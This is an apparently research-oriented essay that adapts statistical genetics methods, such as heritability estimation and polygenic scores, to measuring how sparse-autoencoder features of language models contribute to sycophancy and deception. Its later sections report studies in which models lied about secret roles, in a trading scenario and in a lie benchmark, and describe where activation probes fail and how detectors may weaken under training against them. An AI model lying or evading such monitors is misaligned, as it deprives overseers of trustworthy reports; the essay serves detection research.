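An auditor rarely knows in advance whether a tendency involves few or many of the features in her dictionary, and choosing the test after seeing the results would produce extra false alarms. The simplest solution is to run two tests and allow each half of the permitted false alarms. Arias-Castro and colleagues suggest combining the sum of squares with higher criticism to cover all values of α. Combining the sum of squares with the largest score works just as well in the example above. With each test set to 2.5 per cent, the pair detects Case A about 99 per cent of the time and Case B almost always. In both cases, the detection rate is less than one percentage point lower than with the better test alone.

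An auditor can include more tests by using the adaptive sum of powered scores, a method from genetics that computes the sum of zⱼ^k for several values of k. Setting k = 1 gives the plain sum, which is best for dense shifts in the same direction, and k = 2 gives the sum of squares. Larger values of k give more weight to the biggest scores, and in the limit only the largest one counts. The method takes the smallest p-value among these tests and checks how unusual it is by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of k, on data with shuffled labels.

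The Cauchy combination test avoids most of the shuffling. It converts the p-values P₁, …, Pₘ of m tests into a single number,

C = (1/m) × [tan(π(0.5 − P₁)) + … + tan(π(0.5 − Pₘ))]

and the combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(C)/π. If two tests both give 0.03, the combined value is 0.03, where a Bonferroni correction would give 0.06. If one gives 0.001 and the other 0.6, both methods give about 0.002. The formula is approximately right for small p-values even when the tests are correlated with one another, as tests computed from the same z-scores always are. The p-values that go into it still have to be correct, so the sum of squares needs a threshold that allows for correlated features before it can be combined with anything else.

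## Estimating how much all features contribute in total

With enough prompts, a global test will detect even a trivial signal, so the auditor can't tell from a positive result whether her features account for most of a tendency or almost none of it. Geneticists have a way to measure the total contribution of all variants, and they applied it to height when they had found very few of those responsible.

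### The missing heritability of height

Studies of relatives put the heritability of height at about 80 per cent. By 2010, association studies of tens of thousands of people had found about 50 variants linked to height, which together explained about 5 per cent of the variation. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a larger study, of more than 180,000 people, that raised the count to 180. None of these variants explained more than 0.11 per cent of the variation, and together they still explained only just over 10 per cent. Geneticists called the gap the missing heritability. Some suspected that it came from interactions between genes, and others blamed rare variants the studies had not measured.

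Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, tested a simpler explanation, that the studies had measured many of the right variants but each effect was too small to reach significance. They took 294,831 variants in 3,925 unrelated people and estimated how much of the variation in height all the variants explained together, without testing any of them individually. They estimated 45 per cent, with a standard error of 8 percentage points, and known variants accounted for only 5 of those 45 points.

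Much larger studies later supported this estimate. In 2022, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* reported 12,111 individually significant variants that together account for nearly all the heritability from common variants. Finding them required data from 5.4 million people, more than a thousand times as many as Yang and colleagues needed to estimate the total.

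### The random-effects model

The method starts from an ordinary regression,

y = Xβ + e

where y lists the heights of N people, X has a row for each person and a column for each of p variants, β lists the variants' effects, and e is everything else that influences height. Suppose that height and every variant have mean 0 and variance 1. With 294,831 effects and only 3,925 people, ordinary regression can't estimate β, because infinitely many sets of effects fit the data perfectly.

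The random-effects model treats each effect as a random draw from a distribution with mean 0 and variance h²/p. That leaves one main unknown, h², which is the share of variance explained by all the variants together. To see how the data reveal it, take two people, i and k, and multiply their heights. Averaged over the possible draws, the product is

(h²/p) × (xᵢ₁xₖ₁ + xᵢ₂xₖ₂ + … + xᵢₚxₖₚ) = h²Aᵢₖ

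where Aᵢₖ, the sum divided by p, measures how similar the two people's variants are. The values for all pairs form the similarity matrix, A = XXᵀ/p. If the variants matter, people with more similar variants will tend to have more similar heights, and h² is the strength of that relationship.

The relationship is far too weak to see in any one pair, but 3,925 people form 7.7 million pairs, which is enough to estimate it. Among unrelated people, A has a standard deviation of only about 0.0045. If h² is 0.45, a pair with a similarity of 0.01 has an expected product of 0.0045, while the products themselves have a standard deviation of about 1. As a check, Yang and colleagues regressed the squared difference in height for each pair on the pair's similarity. The expected value is 2 − 2h²A, so their slope of −1.01 gives an h² of about 0.51. Their main estimate of 0.45 came from restricted maximum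 likelihood, which finds the value of h² that makes the observed heights most probable and is more precise than the regression on pairs. Geneticists call this model and fitting method together GREML.

Visscher, Hemani and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Power to Detect Genetic (Co)Variance of Complex Traits Using SNP Data*, worked out the precision of the estimate. For unrelated individuals, the standard error is approximately

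√(2 / Var(A)) / N

where Var(A) is the variance of the similarities between different people. For common human variants this comes to about 316/N. With 3,925 people the formula gives 0.081, and the standard error that Yang and colleagues reported was 0.083. Doubling the sample halves the error, whereas for an ordinary average it would take four times as many people, because the number of pairs grows with the square of N.

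The evidence that height is polygenic, with many small effects, is the gap between the 45 per cent that all the variants explain together and the 5 per cent that the significant ones explain. The total alone wouldn't show this, since three variants that each explained 15 per cent would also add up to 45. Geneticists later divided the total among the chromosomes and found that each chromosome's share was proportional to its length, as expected if the relevant variants were scattered across the genome.

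### LD score regression

GREML needs each person's variants, which privacy rules usually keep out of public datasets. Studies instead publish one test statistic per variant. *Consistency of heritability estimation from summary statistics in high-dimensional linear models* (Azriel, Davenport and Schwartzman, 2025) analyses LD score regression, the most widely used method for estimating heritability from these statistics.

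LD stands for linkage disequilibrium, the tendency for people to inherit certain variants together, which makes those variants correlated. As Broekema, Bakker and Jonkers (2020), in *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization*, explain, an association study can't separate a variant's own signal from the signals of others closely linked to it. This is a nuisance for anyone trying to find the variant responsible, but it also means that a variant with many linked neighbours should have a larger test statistic on average. The LD score of variant j adds up its squared correlations with all the variants, including its correlation of 1 with itself:

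ℓⱼ = rⱼ₁² + rⱼ₂² + … + rⱼₚ²

If many small effects are spread evenly over the genome, then

average of zⱼ² = 1 + Na + (Nh²/p) × ℓⱼ

where zⱼ is the variant's z-score and a is the contribution of confounding, for instance from differences in ancestry. Plotting the squared z-scores against the LD scores gives a line with a slope of Nh²/p, so multiplying the slope by p/N gives h². The intercept is 1 + Na, so it should be 1 if there is no confounding. In a schizophrenia study of about 70,000 people, the squared scores averaged 1.61 and the intercept was 1.07, which suggested that most of the excess over 1 came from real genetic effects.

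That reading of the intercept assumes that confounding raises every score by the same amount, regardless of its LD score. Azriel and colleagues show that when a sample mixes populations with different genetic make-up, the estimate of h² is still biased even when the intercept is left free.

They also prove that a simpler version, with the intercept fixed at 1, converges on the right answer as the data grow if the predictors are only weakly correlated on average and no small group of effects is much larger than the rest. The second condition makes the method better suited to diffuse tendencies than to concentrated ones. An auditor who already knows of a few strong features could include them as ordinary predictors and estimate the share that the remaining features explain.

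She would usually have the activations and could use GREML. LD score regression might be useful to outsiders if a company published a z-score for every feature but kept its prompts and activations private. They would also need the correlations between features, measured on prompts similar to the company's.

### Testing a group at a time

Geneticists who test variants in groups, such as all the rare variants in one gene, first compute a score Sⱼ for each variant, which is positive if people with the variant tend to have higher values of the trait than expected and negative if they tend to have lower ones. Lee, Abecasis and colleagues (2014), in *Rare-Variant Association Analysis*, compare two main ways of combining these scores, each with a weight wⱼ for every variant:

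burden test: (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₘSₘ)²

SKAT: w₁²S₁² + w₂²S₂² + … + wₘ²Sₘ²

In the burden test opposite effects cancel, as in any plain sum. SKAT, the sequence kernel association test, squares each score first, so direction doesn't matter. For ten independent variants with equal weights, and with scores in standard deviations, the difference is easy to see:

| Scores | Burden test, p-value | SKAT, p-value |
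|---|---|---|
| Ten of +1 | 0.002 | 0.44 |
| Five of +2 and five of −2 | 1 | 0.00002 |

Wu, Lee and colleagues, in *Rare Variant Association Testing for Sequencing Data*, derive SKAT from the same random-effects model as GREML. They assume that the effects in a group have mean 0 and a variance proportional to τ, and test whether τ is zero. The test statistic can also be written as

Q = (y − μ)ᵀK(y − μ)

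where μ is the trait value predicted without the variants, and K is a similarity matrix like A but computed from one group. SKAT therefore tests whether a group explains any of the variance, while GREML estimates how much. With equal weights, SKAT is the sum-of-squares test applied to a single group.

Since the directions of the effects are rarely known, Lee, Abecasis and colleagues favour combined tests such as SKAT-O, which tries a range of mixtures of the two statistics and corrects for having chosen the best one. Grouping helped in one of their examples, a study of Alzheimer's disease in which the variants in the gene PLD3 had a joint p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, although no single variant had a p-value below 10⁻⁶. In another of their examples, individual variants in two genes linked to blood lipids gave clearer evidence than each gene as a whole, probably because only a few variants in each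 gene mattered.

An auditor might group features whose labels are about praise, or features that tend to be active together. She would have to choose the groups and weights without looking at the model's behavior on the test prompts, because otherwise the p-values would be too small. A burden test would suit a group whose features are all expected to push towards agreement, and SKAT would be safer for a group in which some may push away from it.

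### From people to prompts

No published study appears to have used GREML, LD score regression or SKAT to measure how much a language model's features contribute to sycophancy, deception or a similar tendency. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports an h² for each of many traits, but this is the share of a trait's variation that a few common factors account for in a factor analysis. Yap's ridge probes are more like these three methods, but they predict whether a prompt encourages a trait, which may differ from how the model responds to the prompt.

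The genetic methods could be translated in two ways, depending on whether the individuals are prompts or models.

| Genetics | One model, many prompts | Many fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Prompt | Model |
| Variant | Activity of one feature on the prompt | Average activity of one feature over a fixed set of prompts |
| Trait | Graded behaviour on the prompt | Average grade over the same set |
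| Linked variants | Features active on the same prompts | Features that training changes together |
| Close relatives | Prompts made from one template | Models trained on nearly the same data |
| Heritability from measured variants | Share of the variance between prompts | Share of the variance between models |

For a single model, an auditor studying sycophancy could proceed as follows:

1. Collect several thousand prompts in which a user states a wrong belief, with as much variety in topic and wording as possible.
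2. Record every feature's activity at the last token of the prompt. The model has not started its answer at that point, so the answer can't have influenced the features.
3. Grade the behaviour, preferably on a continuous scale. One option is the logarithm of how many times more probable the user's answer is than the correct one.
4. Standardise the features and grades, compute the similarity between every pair of prompts, and estimate h².
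5. Shuffle the grades among the prompts and repeat the estimate many times. The regression on pairs should then give values scattered around zero.

### An example with 16,384 features

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 independent features, and 1,000 of them together explain 20 per cent of the variance in sycophancy over 5,000 prompts. If those 1,000 features have equal effects, each explains 0.02 per cent of the variance. Each one's correlation with sycophancy is then √0.0002, or about 0.014, so its expected z-score is 0.014 × √5,000, or about 1.

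The Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features is a z-score of about 4.7. An active feature would pass it by luck about once in 8,000 tries, so the auditor has roughly one chance in nine of finding any of the thousand active features. If she did find one, she would overestimate its share of the variance, because a z-score of 4.7 implies a share of 0.44 per cent, about 22 times the true figure. She would need about 109,000 prompts to give each active feature an even chance of passing.

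The total is much easier to estimate. When the features are independent, every LD score is 1 and the formula for the average squared z-score, without confounding, rearranges to

h² = (average of z² − 1) × p/N

In this example the squared scores average 1.061, so the estimated share is 0.061 × 16,384/5,000 = 0.20. The similarity between two prompts has a variance of 1/p, so the standard error from Visscher and colleagues' formula is √(2p)/N = 181/5,000, or about 0.036. The auditor would typically report a share of 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 13 to 27 per cent. She would have good evidence of a substantial diffuse signal but could not name any feature behind it.

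If three features explained the same 20 per cent, the total would still be 0.20, but each feature would have a z-score of about 18. Comparing the total with the share that significant features explain therefore shows whether a tendency is concentrated in a few features or spread across many, as it did for height.

Larger dictionaries need more prompts, although the number grows only with the square root of the number of features:

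| Independent features | Standard error with 5,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a standard error of 0.036 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.036 | 5,000 |
| 65,536 | 0.072 | 10,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.40 | about 55,000 |

Real features are correlated, so the auditor should measure Var(A) in her own data rather than assume it is 1/p. The human figure of 0.00002 is what 50,000 independent variants would produce, but Yang and colleagues measured about six times that many variants. Correlation among features would similarly reduce the standard errors in the table, but it can also bias the estimate if the correlated features have unusually large or small effects.

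### Where features differ from variants

A rarely active feature can make two unrelated prompts look closely related. In genetics, a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and Yang and colleagues dropped variants with a frequency below 1 per cent. But many SAE features are inactive on almost every prompt. Suppose a feature is active, with equal strength, on two of 5,000 prompts. After standardising, its value on each of them is about 50, so it adds 50 × 50/16,384 = 0.15 to their similarity. The normal spread of similarities in this example is only 0.008.

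Some of the theory allows for predictors that aren't normally distributed. Azriel and colleagues cover them, and *Uncertainty of high-dimensional genetic data prediction with polygenic risk scores* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model with many small effects in which the predictors need only have a bounded eighth moment. This condition still rules out very extreme values, and a feature active on one prompt in ten thousand has an eighth moment of about a trillion. The simplest remedy is to remove features active on fewer than, say, 1 per cent of the prompts, but this would also remove any part of the tendency that they carry.

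*Interactions.* GREML adds up separate effects, but a feature for the user's confidence might matter only when a feature for uncertainty is also active. The additive share leaves out most of such an effect. SKAT can include interactions if K is chosen differently. For example, one version uses the square of one plus the weighted similarity, which brings in products of pairs of variants. All 16,384 features would form about 134 million pairs, so this would be more practical for small groups of features.

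*Near-duplicate prompts.* Yang and colleagues removed 334 of their 4,259 volunteers so that no remaining pair was more closely related than distant cousins. Relatives may be alike for reasons that the measured variants don't capture, and the model would wrongly attribute this likeness to the variants. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* reports a similar heritability for height, 44.7 per cent, in 14,419 African-American adults, but notes that even slight hidden relatedness could have biased the estimate. Evaluation sets often contain hundreds of prompts made from one template with different names or facts. These are like large families, so an auditor should keep one prompt per template or compare only prompts from different templates.

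The estimate would be too low if the SAE had no features for part of the tendency. Yang and colleagues found a similar shortfall in simulations where the true heritability was 80 per cent. They estimated it at about 82 per cent when the variants responsible were among those measured, but only 68 per cent when they weren't, and about 43 per cent when the missing variants were also rarer than most. Unlike geneticists, the auditor also has the SAE's reconstruction error. She could compute a second similarity matrix from it, fit both matrices together, and estimate how much of the variance comes from the features and how much from what the SAE left out.

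In genetics, the remainder e includes upbringing, diet and chance. A model's next-token probabilities depend only on the prompt and the weights, and the activations carry the information from the prompt that the model uses. If the grade comes from these probabilities, whatever the features fail to explain must be nonlinear, missing from the dictionary or represented somewhere the auditor didn't record activations. A share above zero is therefore unsurprising. Even features that only represent a prompt's topic could explain some of the variance, since models may be more sycophantic about some topics than others. The auditor would learn more by comparing the share for sycophancy with that for an unrelated behaviour, or by comparing shares between layers.

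The estimate can also change with the details of the calculation. Muneeb and Ascher (2026), in *Benchmarking Heritability Estimation Strategies Across 86 Configurations*, applied 86 combinations of software, data and settings to ten human traits. Their estimates ranged from −0.86 to 2.74, although a true share must lie between 0 and 1, and 15.8 per cent were negative. The choice of algorithm and how the similarity matrix was standardised had the largest effects. However, the study had only about 730 people per trait, for which Visscher and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 0.43, so some of the scatter is expected from the small sample. An auditor with several thousand prompts should see less scatter, but would still need to report her settings and try alternatives. *Heritability estimation using genetic similarity representation* (2026) proposes a method that makes fewer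 assumptions about the effects and the predictors, which might suit SAE features better.

### A constant tendency has no variance to explain

All these methods explain differences, so a gene that everyone shares contributes nothing to the estimate. Likewise, within one model, a tendency that is equally strong on every prompt has no variance for its features to explain.

Most tendencies will vary somewhat between prompts, but the estimate of h² still doesn't reflect their average level. If a model has an average sycophancy score of 0.1 and its score rises by 0.7 on every prompt, it becomes far more sycophantic, but each prompt's distance from the average stays the same, and so does the estimate. A feature that is always active at the same level drops out of the calculation, because standardising subtracts its average. This is a serious gap for safety, since the auditor may care most about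 a disposition that training has instilled across all prompts. The estimate also misses a tendency to deceive that appears only under conditions absent from her prompts.

Measuring what causes a model's average level of a tendency requires comparing it with other models. *DEPART* (2026) suggests how large the differences between models can be. It divides the variation in benchmark scores among models, languages and other sources, without using internal features. In one group of language-understanding tests, differences between models accounted for 66.7 per cent of the variance. Those tests measured accuracy, and the figure for sycophancy could be very different, but a study of a single model would miss all the variation between models.

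In principle, the auditor could treat fine-tuned models as the individuals, with one sycophancy score for each. The models should share a base model and a dictionary, because otherwise feature 500 in one model wouldn't correspond to feature 500 in another. The main difficulty is that the method needs many models. With 16,384 independent features and N models, the standard error is 181/N, so 100 models would give an error of 1.8 for a quantity that can't exceed 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 1,800 models.

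Fewer models might be enough if fine-tuned models differ in only a few main ways, because their similarities would then vary more. Similarly, in *Genome-wide association study of growth-related traits in mandarin fish (Siniperca chuatsi)*, three dimensions account for 65 per cent of the genetic variance among 98 fish, and the standard errors are around 0.3, compared with about 3.2 for the same number of unrelated people. Even so, the estimate for body height, 0.53 with a standard error of 0.29, was not statistically significant. A hundred fine-tuned models might well give a similarly imprecise estimate.

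Creating the variation artificially would take fewer resources, though this approach also appears to be untested. An experimenter could make thousands of altered copies of one model by randomly nudging many features up or down, then measure each copy's average sycophancy on the same prompts. Because the nudges are random, they would be independent of one another and of the prompts' topics. The experimenter could then estimate how much of the variation between copies comes from the sum of many small effects, including effects from features that are normally constant. The estimate would still depend on the size of the nudges, and it would measure how sensitive the tendency is to the model's features rather than how the original model acquired it.

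## Adding weak features into one score

If all the features in a dictionary together explain 20 per cent of the variation in sycophancy, the auditor knows that a signal exists but not which answers are sycophantic. To flag answers, she needs a score for each one, which she can get by adding up the weak features. Geneticists call such a sum a polygenic score.

### The 2009 schizophrenia study

A polygenic score requires two samples with no people in common. In the first, the discovery sample, researchers estimate a weight bⱼ for each variant, usually by testing the variants one at a time. They then compute a score for every person i in the second, the target sample:

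Sᵢ = b₁xᵢ₁ + b₂xᵢ₂ + … + bₘxᵢₘ

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that person i has. Finally, researchers check whether people with higher scores are more likely to have the trait. These people must come from a separate sample because the weights partly fit the noise in the discovery sample.

The International Schizophrenia Consortium made the method well known with *Common polygenic variation contributes to risk of schizophrenia that overlaps with bipolar* (2009), a study of 3,322 people with schizophrenia and 3,587 without it. Testing up to a million variants one at a time gave good evidence for only one region of the genome. The consortium then chose 74,062 roughly independent variants and built scores from those that passed very loose thresholds. In one test, it estimated the weights in men and kept every variant with a p-value below 0.5. If no variant were related to schizophrenia,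 about 37,031 would be expected to pass by chance, and 37,655 passed. Although the score was mostly noise, it was higher on average in women with schizophrenia than in women without it (p = 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁹), and it explained about 3 per cent of the variance.

Prediction generally improved as the consortium loosened the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. To interpret this, the consortium simulated many possible sets of effects. If only 100 common variants had been responsible, most would have passed a threshold of 0.01, and adding more variants would have made the score worse. The simulations that matched the data all had many contributing variants, which together explained about a third of the variation in risk. However, Dudbridge (2013) showed in *Power and Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Risk Scores* that the same pattern can appear when 90 per cent of the variants have no effect. So the pattern is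 evidence that thousands of variants have weak effects, but not that nearly every variant has one.

The consortium also tested the schizophrenia score on other diseases. The score predicted bipolar disorder in two samples, explaining 1.9 and 1.4 per cent of the variance, but did not predict any of six non-psychiatric diseases, such as type 2 diabetes. An auditor could likewise test whether a sycophancy score also predicts lying, and whether it predicts things it shouldn't, such as answer length.

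### Probes as polygenic scores

A linear probe is also a weighted sum, with weights that researchers fit on one set of examples and test on another. The simplest version, which Moustafa and colleagues call a mass-mean probe, uses the difference between the average activations of deceptive and honest answers as its weights. If the auditor computes it on standardised SAE features, each feature's weight is proportional to its correlation with the label, so the result is a polygenic score that includes every feature. Logistic and ridge probes fit all the weights jointly, so they can account for correlations between features.

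A probe trained on ordinary activations also adds up dictionary features, though nobody chooses their weights directly. If dⱼ is the direction of feature j, the probe's score is, apart from a constant,

w·h ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

plus whatever the probe gets from the reconstruction error. Every feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to w contributes, whether or not it has a sensible label.

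### How accurate the score can be

Suppose there are M independent, standardised features, and the trait has a variance of 1. With N training examples, each estimated weight bⱼ equals the true effect βⱼ plus noise with a variance of about 1/N. In new examples, two quantities determine how well the score predicts:

- The variance of the score is the sum of the squared weights, which averages h² + M/N. The h² comes from the true effects and the M/N from noise in the weights.
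- The covariance between the score and the trait averages h², because the noise is unrelated to the true effects.

The share of variance that the score predicts is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the score:

R² = h⁴ / (h² + M/N)

In this formula, h² is the share of variance that all the features would explain if their true effects were known. R² can't exceed h², and it approaches h² only when N is much larger than M/h².

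In *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008) derived an equivalent formula for the correlation between predicted and true genetic values, without assuming how the effects are distributed. In one of their simulations, the formula gave a correlation of 0.100, while the simulated value was 0.097 when every variant could have an effect and 0.101 when 95 per cent of them had none. The formula assumes that predictors are independent and that their effects add up. Daetwyler and colleagues also gave a version for samples in which researchers deliberately include many examples of a rare outcome, but *Novel Genetic Analysis for Case-Control Genome-Wide Association Studies* reports that this version underestimates accuracy, especially for rare diseases with high heritability.

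*Genetics and educational attainment* (Cesarini and Visscher, 2017) applied the formula to years of schooling. Human genetic variants are so correlated that M is only about 70,000. A score based on data from roughly 400,000 people predicted about 7 per cent of the variance, which implies an h² of 15 per cent. The 162 individually significant variants explained less than 1 per cent, so most of the score's accuracy came from variants that had not reached significance.

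The second column below gives the formula's values for the auditor's dictionary of 16,384 independent features and an h² of 0.20. The other two columns show how well a score with each value would flag the most sycophantic tenth of answers, assuming that scores and grades are normally distributed.

| Training examples | Variance predicted (R²) | AUROC | Hits among the 1% of answers with the highest scores |
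|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.2% | 0.56 | 16% |
| 50,000 | 7.6% | 0.65 | 29% |
| 500,000 | 17.2% | 0.73 | 42% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 0.74 | 46% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent in the last column. The score reaches half its maximum R² at about 82,000 examples, where M/N equals h².

### Detecting a signal is easier than flagging an answer

With 5,000 training examples, the score has a correlation of only 0.107 with sycophancy. If the auditor tests it on 5,000 fresh prompts, that correlation will typically be 7.6 standard errors above zero, so she can be almost certain that the features carry some information about sycophancy. But 84 per cent of the answers she flags will be false alarms.

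A test averages over thousands of prompts, while a flag depends on a single one. Collecting more test prompts makes the auditor surer that the correlation exists, but it doesn't make the score any better at judging one answer because, as Dudbridge explains, accuracy for individuals depends only on the training sample. For example, the schizophrenia score had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁸ in an independent sample of 5,343 people, but it explained 3.2 per cent of the variance, and the consortium wrote that it had "little value for individual risk prediction".

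Dudbridge cites an AUROC of 0.75 as the usual minimum for screening people already thought to be at risk, and 0.99 as sufficient for screening a whole population. Monitoring every answer a model gives is closer to screening a whole population. The auditor's score would not reach even 0.75 with unlimited training data, because her features explain only a fifth of the variance. A weak score could still help her compare average sycophancy between two large groups of answers, or choose which answers to send to a slower, more accurate check.

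Detecting a signal and flagging answers also call for different splits between training and test data. Dudbridge found that an even split is close to optimal for detecting a signal. With only 5,000 prompts in total, an even split detects the signal about 97 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent significance level, while training on 4,500 and testing on 500 detects it only about 63 per cent of the time. For flagging answers, the auditor should put most of the data into training.

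A failed test may therefore be only weak evidence against a score. Dudbridge examined a breast cancer study of 2,287 participants, split nine to one, in which a polygenic score had shown no significant association. He calculated that the study had only a 17 per cent chance of detecting an association even if the variants explained all of the heritability.

### Ridge keeps many small weights, lasso keeps few

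When there are more features than examples, a jointly fitted probe needs a penalty on its weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, and lasso the sum of their absolute values. If the auditor estimates each weight separately and then applies the penalty, ridge multiplies all the weights by the same number below 1, which doesn't change the score's correlation with the trait. In the same setting, lasso applies the soft thresholding that makes a sparse encoder lose small coefficients, so the smallest weights become exactly zero.

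The next table shows the share of variance predicted after training on 5,000 examples, again with 16,384 features and an h² of 0.20. The effect is split equally among 1,000 features in one case and among three features in the other.

| | 1,000 weak features | 3 strong features |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Lasso, threshold of 1 standard error | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Lasso, threshold of 2 standard errors | 0.5% | 16.1% |
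| Lasso, threshold of 3 standard errors | 0.1% | 19.7% |

Ridge does equally well in both cases because it keeps the noise from all 16,384 weights. Lasso with a high threshold removes nearly all of that noise, which is ideal if only three features matter, but in the diffuse case it also removes most of the signal. With a threshold of three standard errors, it keeps about 64 features, of which only about 23 have any effect.

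Comparing the two penalties on held-out prompts therefore gives some evidence about how concentrated a tendency is. If lasso does much better, a few features probably carry most of the signal. If ridge does better, the signal is probably spread across many features, at least in that dictionary. The comparison is less clear when features are correlated, because lasso may keep one of several near-copies and drop the rest, so its short list can stand for a much larger group. Fitting all the weights jointly would change the exact figures in the table.

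### Why probes often need fewer examples

Researchers routinely train useful probes on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, far fewer than 500,000. The title of *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that even a few positive examples can be enough. These results are consistent with the formula, because its inputs can be very different from those in the auditor's example.

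M may be much smaller than the dictionary size. For a probe on ordinary activations, it can't exceed the number of entries in the activation vector, and most of the variation usually lies along far fewer directions. A ridge penalty shrinks the probe's weights most along directions with little variation. If the tendency lies along a direction with a lot of variation, the probe can find it quickly.

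The value of h² may also be much higher with contrastive pairs, because the experimenter decides which prompts tell the model to lie, and that instruction can shift the activation strongly in the same direction every time. With an h² of 0.9, 100 effective directions and only 500 examples, the formula gives an R² of 74 per cent. The auditor's example is harder because she is trying to predict how much the model's behaviour varies across natural prompts, none of which contains an instruction to be sycophantic.

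Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on 131,072 SAE features using 1,000 conversations. If the features were independent, the formula would give an R² below 1 per cent, even with an h² of 1. On one test set the probe had an AUROC of 0.67, which corresponds to an R² of about 9 per cent if lies and honest answers are equally common. The probe was trained on individual tokens, so it had more than 1,000 data points, but tokens from one answer are far from independent. A more likely explanation for the higher R² is that the signal the probe found lies along relatively few directions.

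### Labelled deception features in The Secret Agenda

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wrote a transcript of a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model joins in the sixth round with a secret role, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. An honest answer would probably lose the model the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some had only two trials.

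In Google's Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at SAE features whose automatic labels mention deception. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", among others, stayed inactive in most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and none of these changes stopped the model from lying about its role. Turning down features for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

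This is consistent with deception being spread over many features with unrelated labels, but there are other possible explanations. A feature labelled "deception and betrayal" may detect text about betrayal, and a model can lie without writing about betrayal. The model may also represent its answer as a move in a game rather than as a deception. If deception were spread over many features, changing one at a time would have little effect, so a better test would change many of them together.

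A second experiment used all the features and ignored their labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues made 149 prompts by recombining phrases from an earlier study in which a simulated stock trader receives an illegal tip. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or did neither, which they counted as a refusal. They mapped the SAE activations onto two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar items close together. With SAEs for an 8B and a 70B Llama model, trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters.

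The evidence that aggregate activations detect deception is weak, however. The clusters were judged by eye, and no classifier was tested on held-out prompts, so there is no accuracy figure. Prompts may also cluster together only because they were built from the same phrases. The features that differed most between the two groups in the 8B model were about trading, including "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions". They may have differed only because one group of responses involved a trade. The study also did not apply the aggregate method to the party game, so it can't show that adding up all the features works where labelled features fail.

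### Lie detectors on activations and on SAE features

Moustafa and colleagues made a more direct comparison using Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' 2025 collection of several kinds of lies by open models. They trained their probes on a separate dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four sets from the benchmark. The table shows the AUROC of logistic probes on layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. For the ceiling, they trained a probe on half of a test set and evaluated it on the other half, after asking the model in a follow-up question whether its last response was deceptive.

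| Kind of lie | Activations | SAE features | Ceiling, activations | Ceiling, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The choice of input matters much less than the kind of lie. The ceilings show that the information is often present, so the probes fail mainly because they learned the wrong weights for these lies. Moustafa and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance, and they tried SAE features at only one layer.

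The last row is below 0.5, so the probe ranks lies as more honest than true answers. On Mistral Small 3.1 24B, the corresponding figure for activations was as low as 0.13. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these lies in the opposite direction from ordinary fabrications. The probe may instead be responding to tone, since a model that denies having hazardous knowledge may sound like one carefully refusing a request.

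They also tested whether lying depends on a single direction. They trained a classifier, removed the direction it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 on lies that Mistral told about itself, at the deeper of two layers, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary probe. They describe the signal as "partly distributed". But a signal that depends on only ten directions could also remain after some are removed, so the result doesn't show that lying depends on thousands. The other three test sets had too little signal to be very informative.

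Polygenic scores have a similar problem with new populations. The schizophrenia score was based on people of European descent and explained 3.2 per cent of the variance in European Americans, but only 0.4 per cent in African Americans. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but are correlated with variants that do, and those correlations differ between populations. Correlations between features can also differ between kinds of prompt, and a score that sums thousands of small weights may depend on many of these correlations. Even a detector that transfers well may become less effective once developers train a model against it. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem.

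### Probes and SAEs on unseen data

Two results from 2025 made many researchers doubt that SAEs help with detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested them in difficult conditions, with as few as two training examples, with one class making up 5 per cent of the data, or with up to half of the labels flipped. Adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

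Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of data the detectors had not been trained on. SAE probes did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

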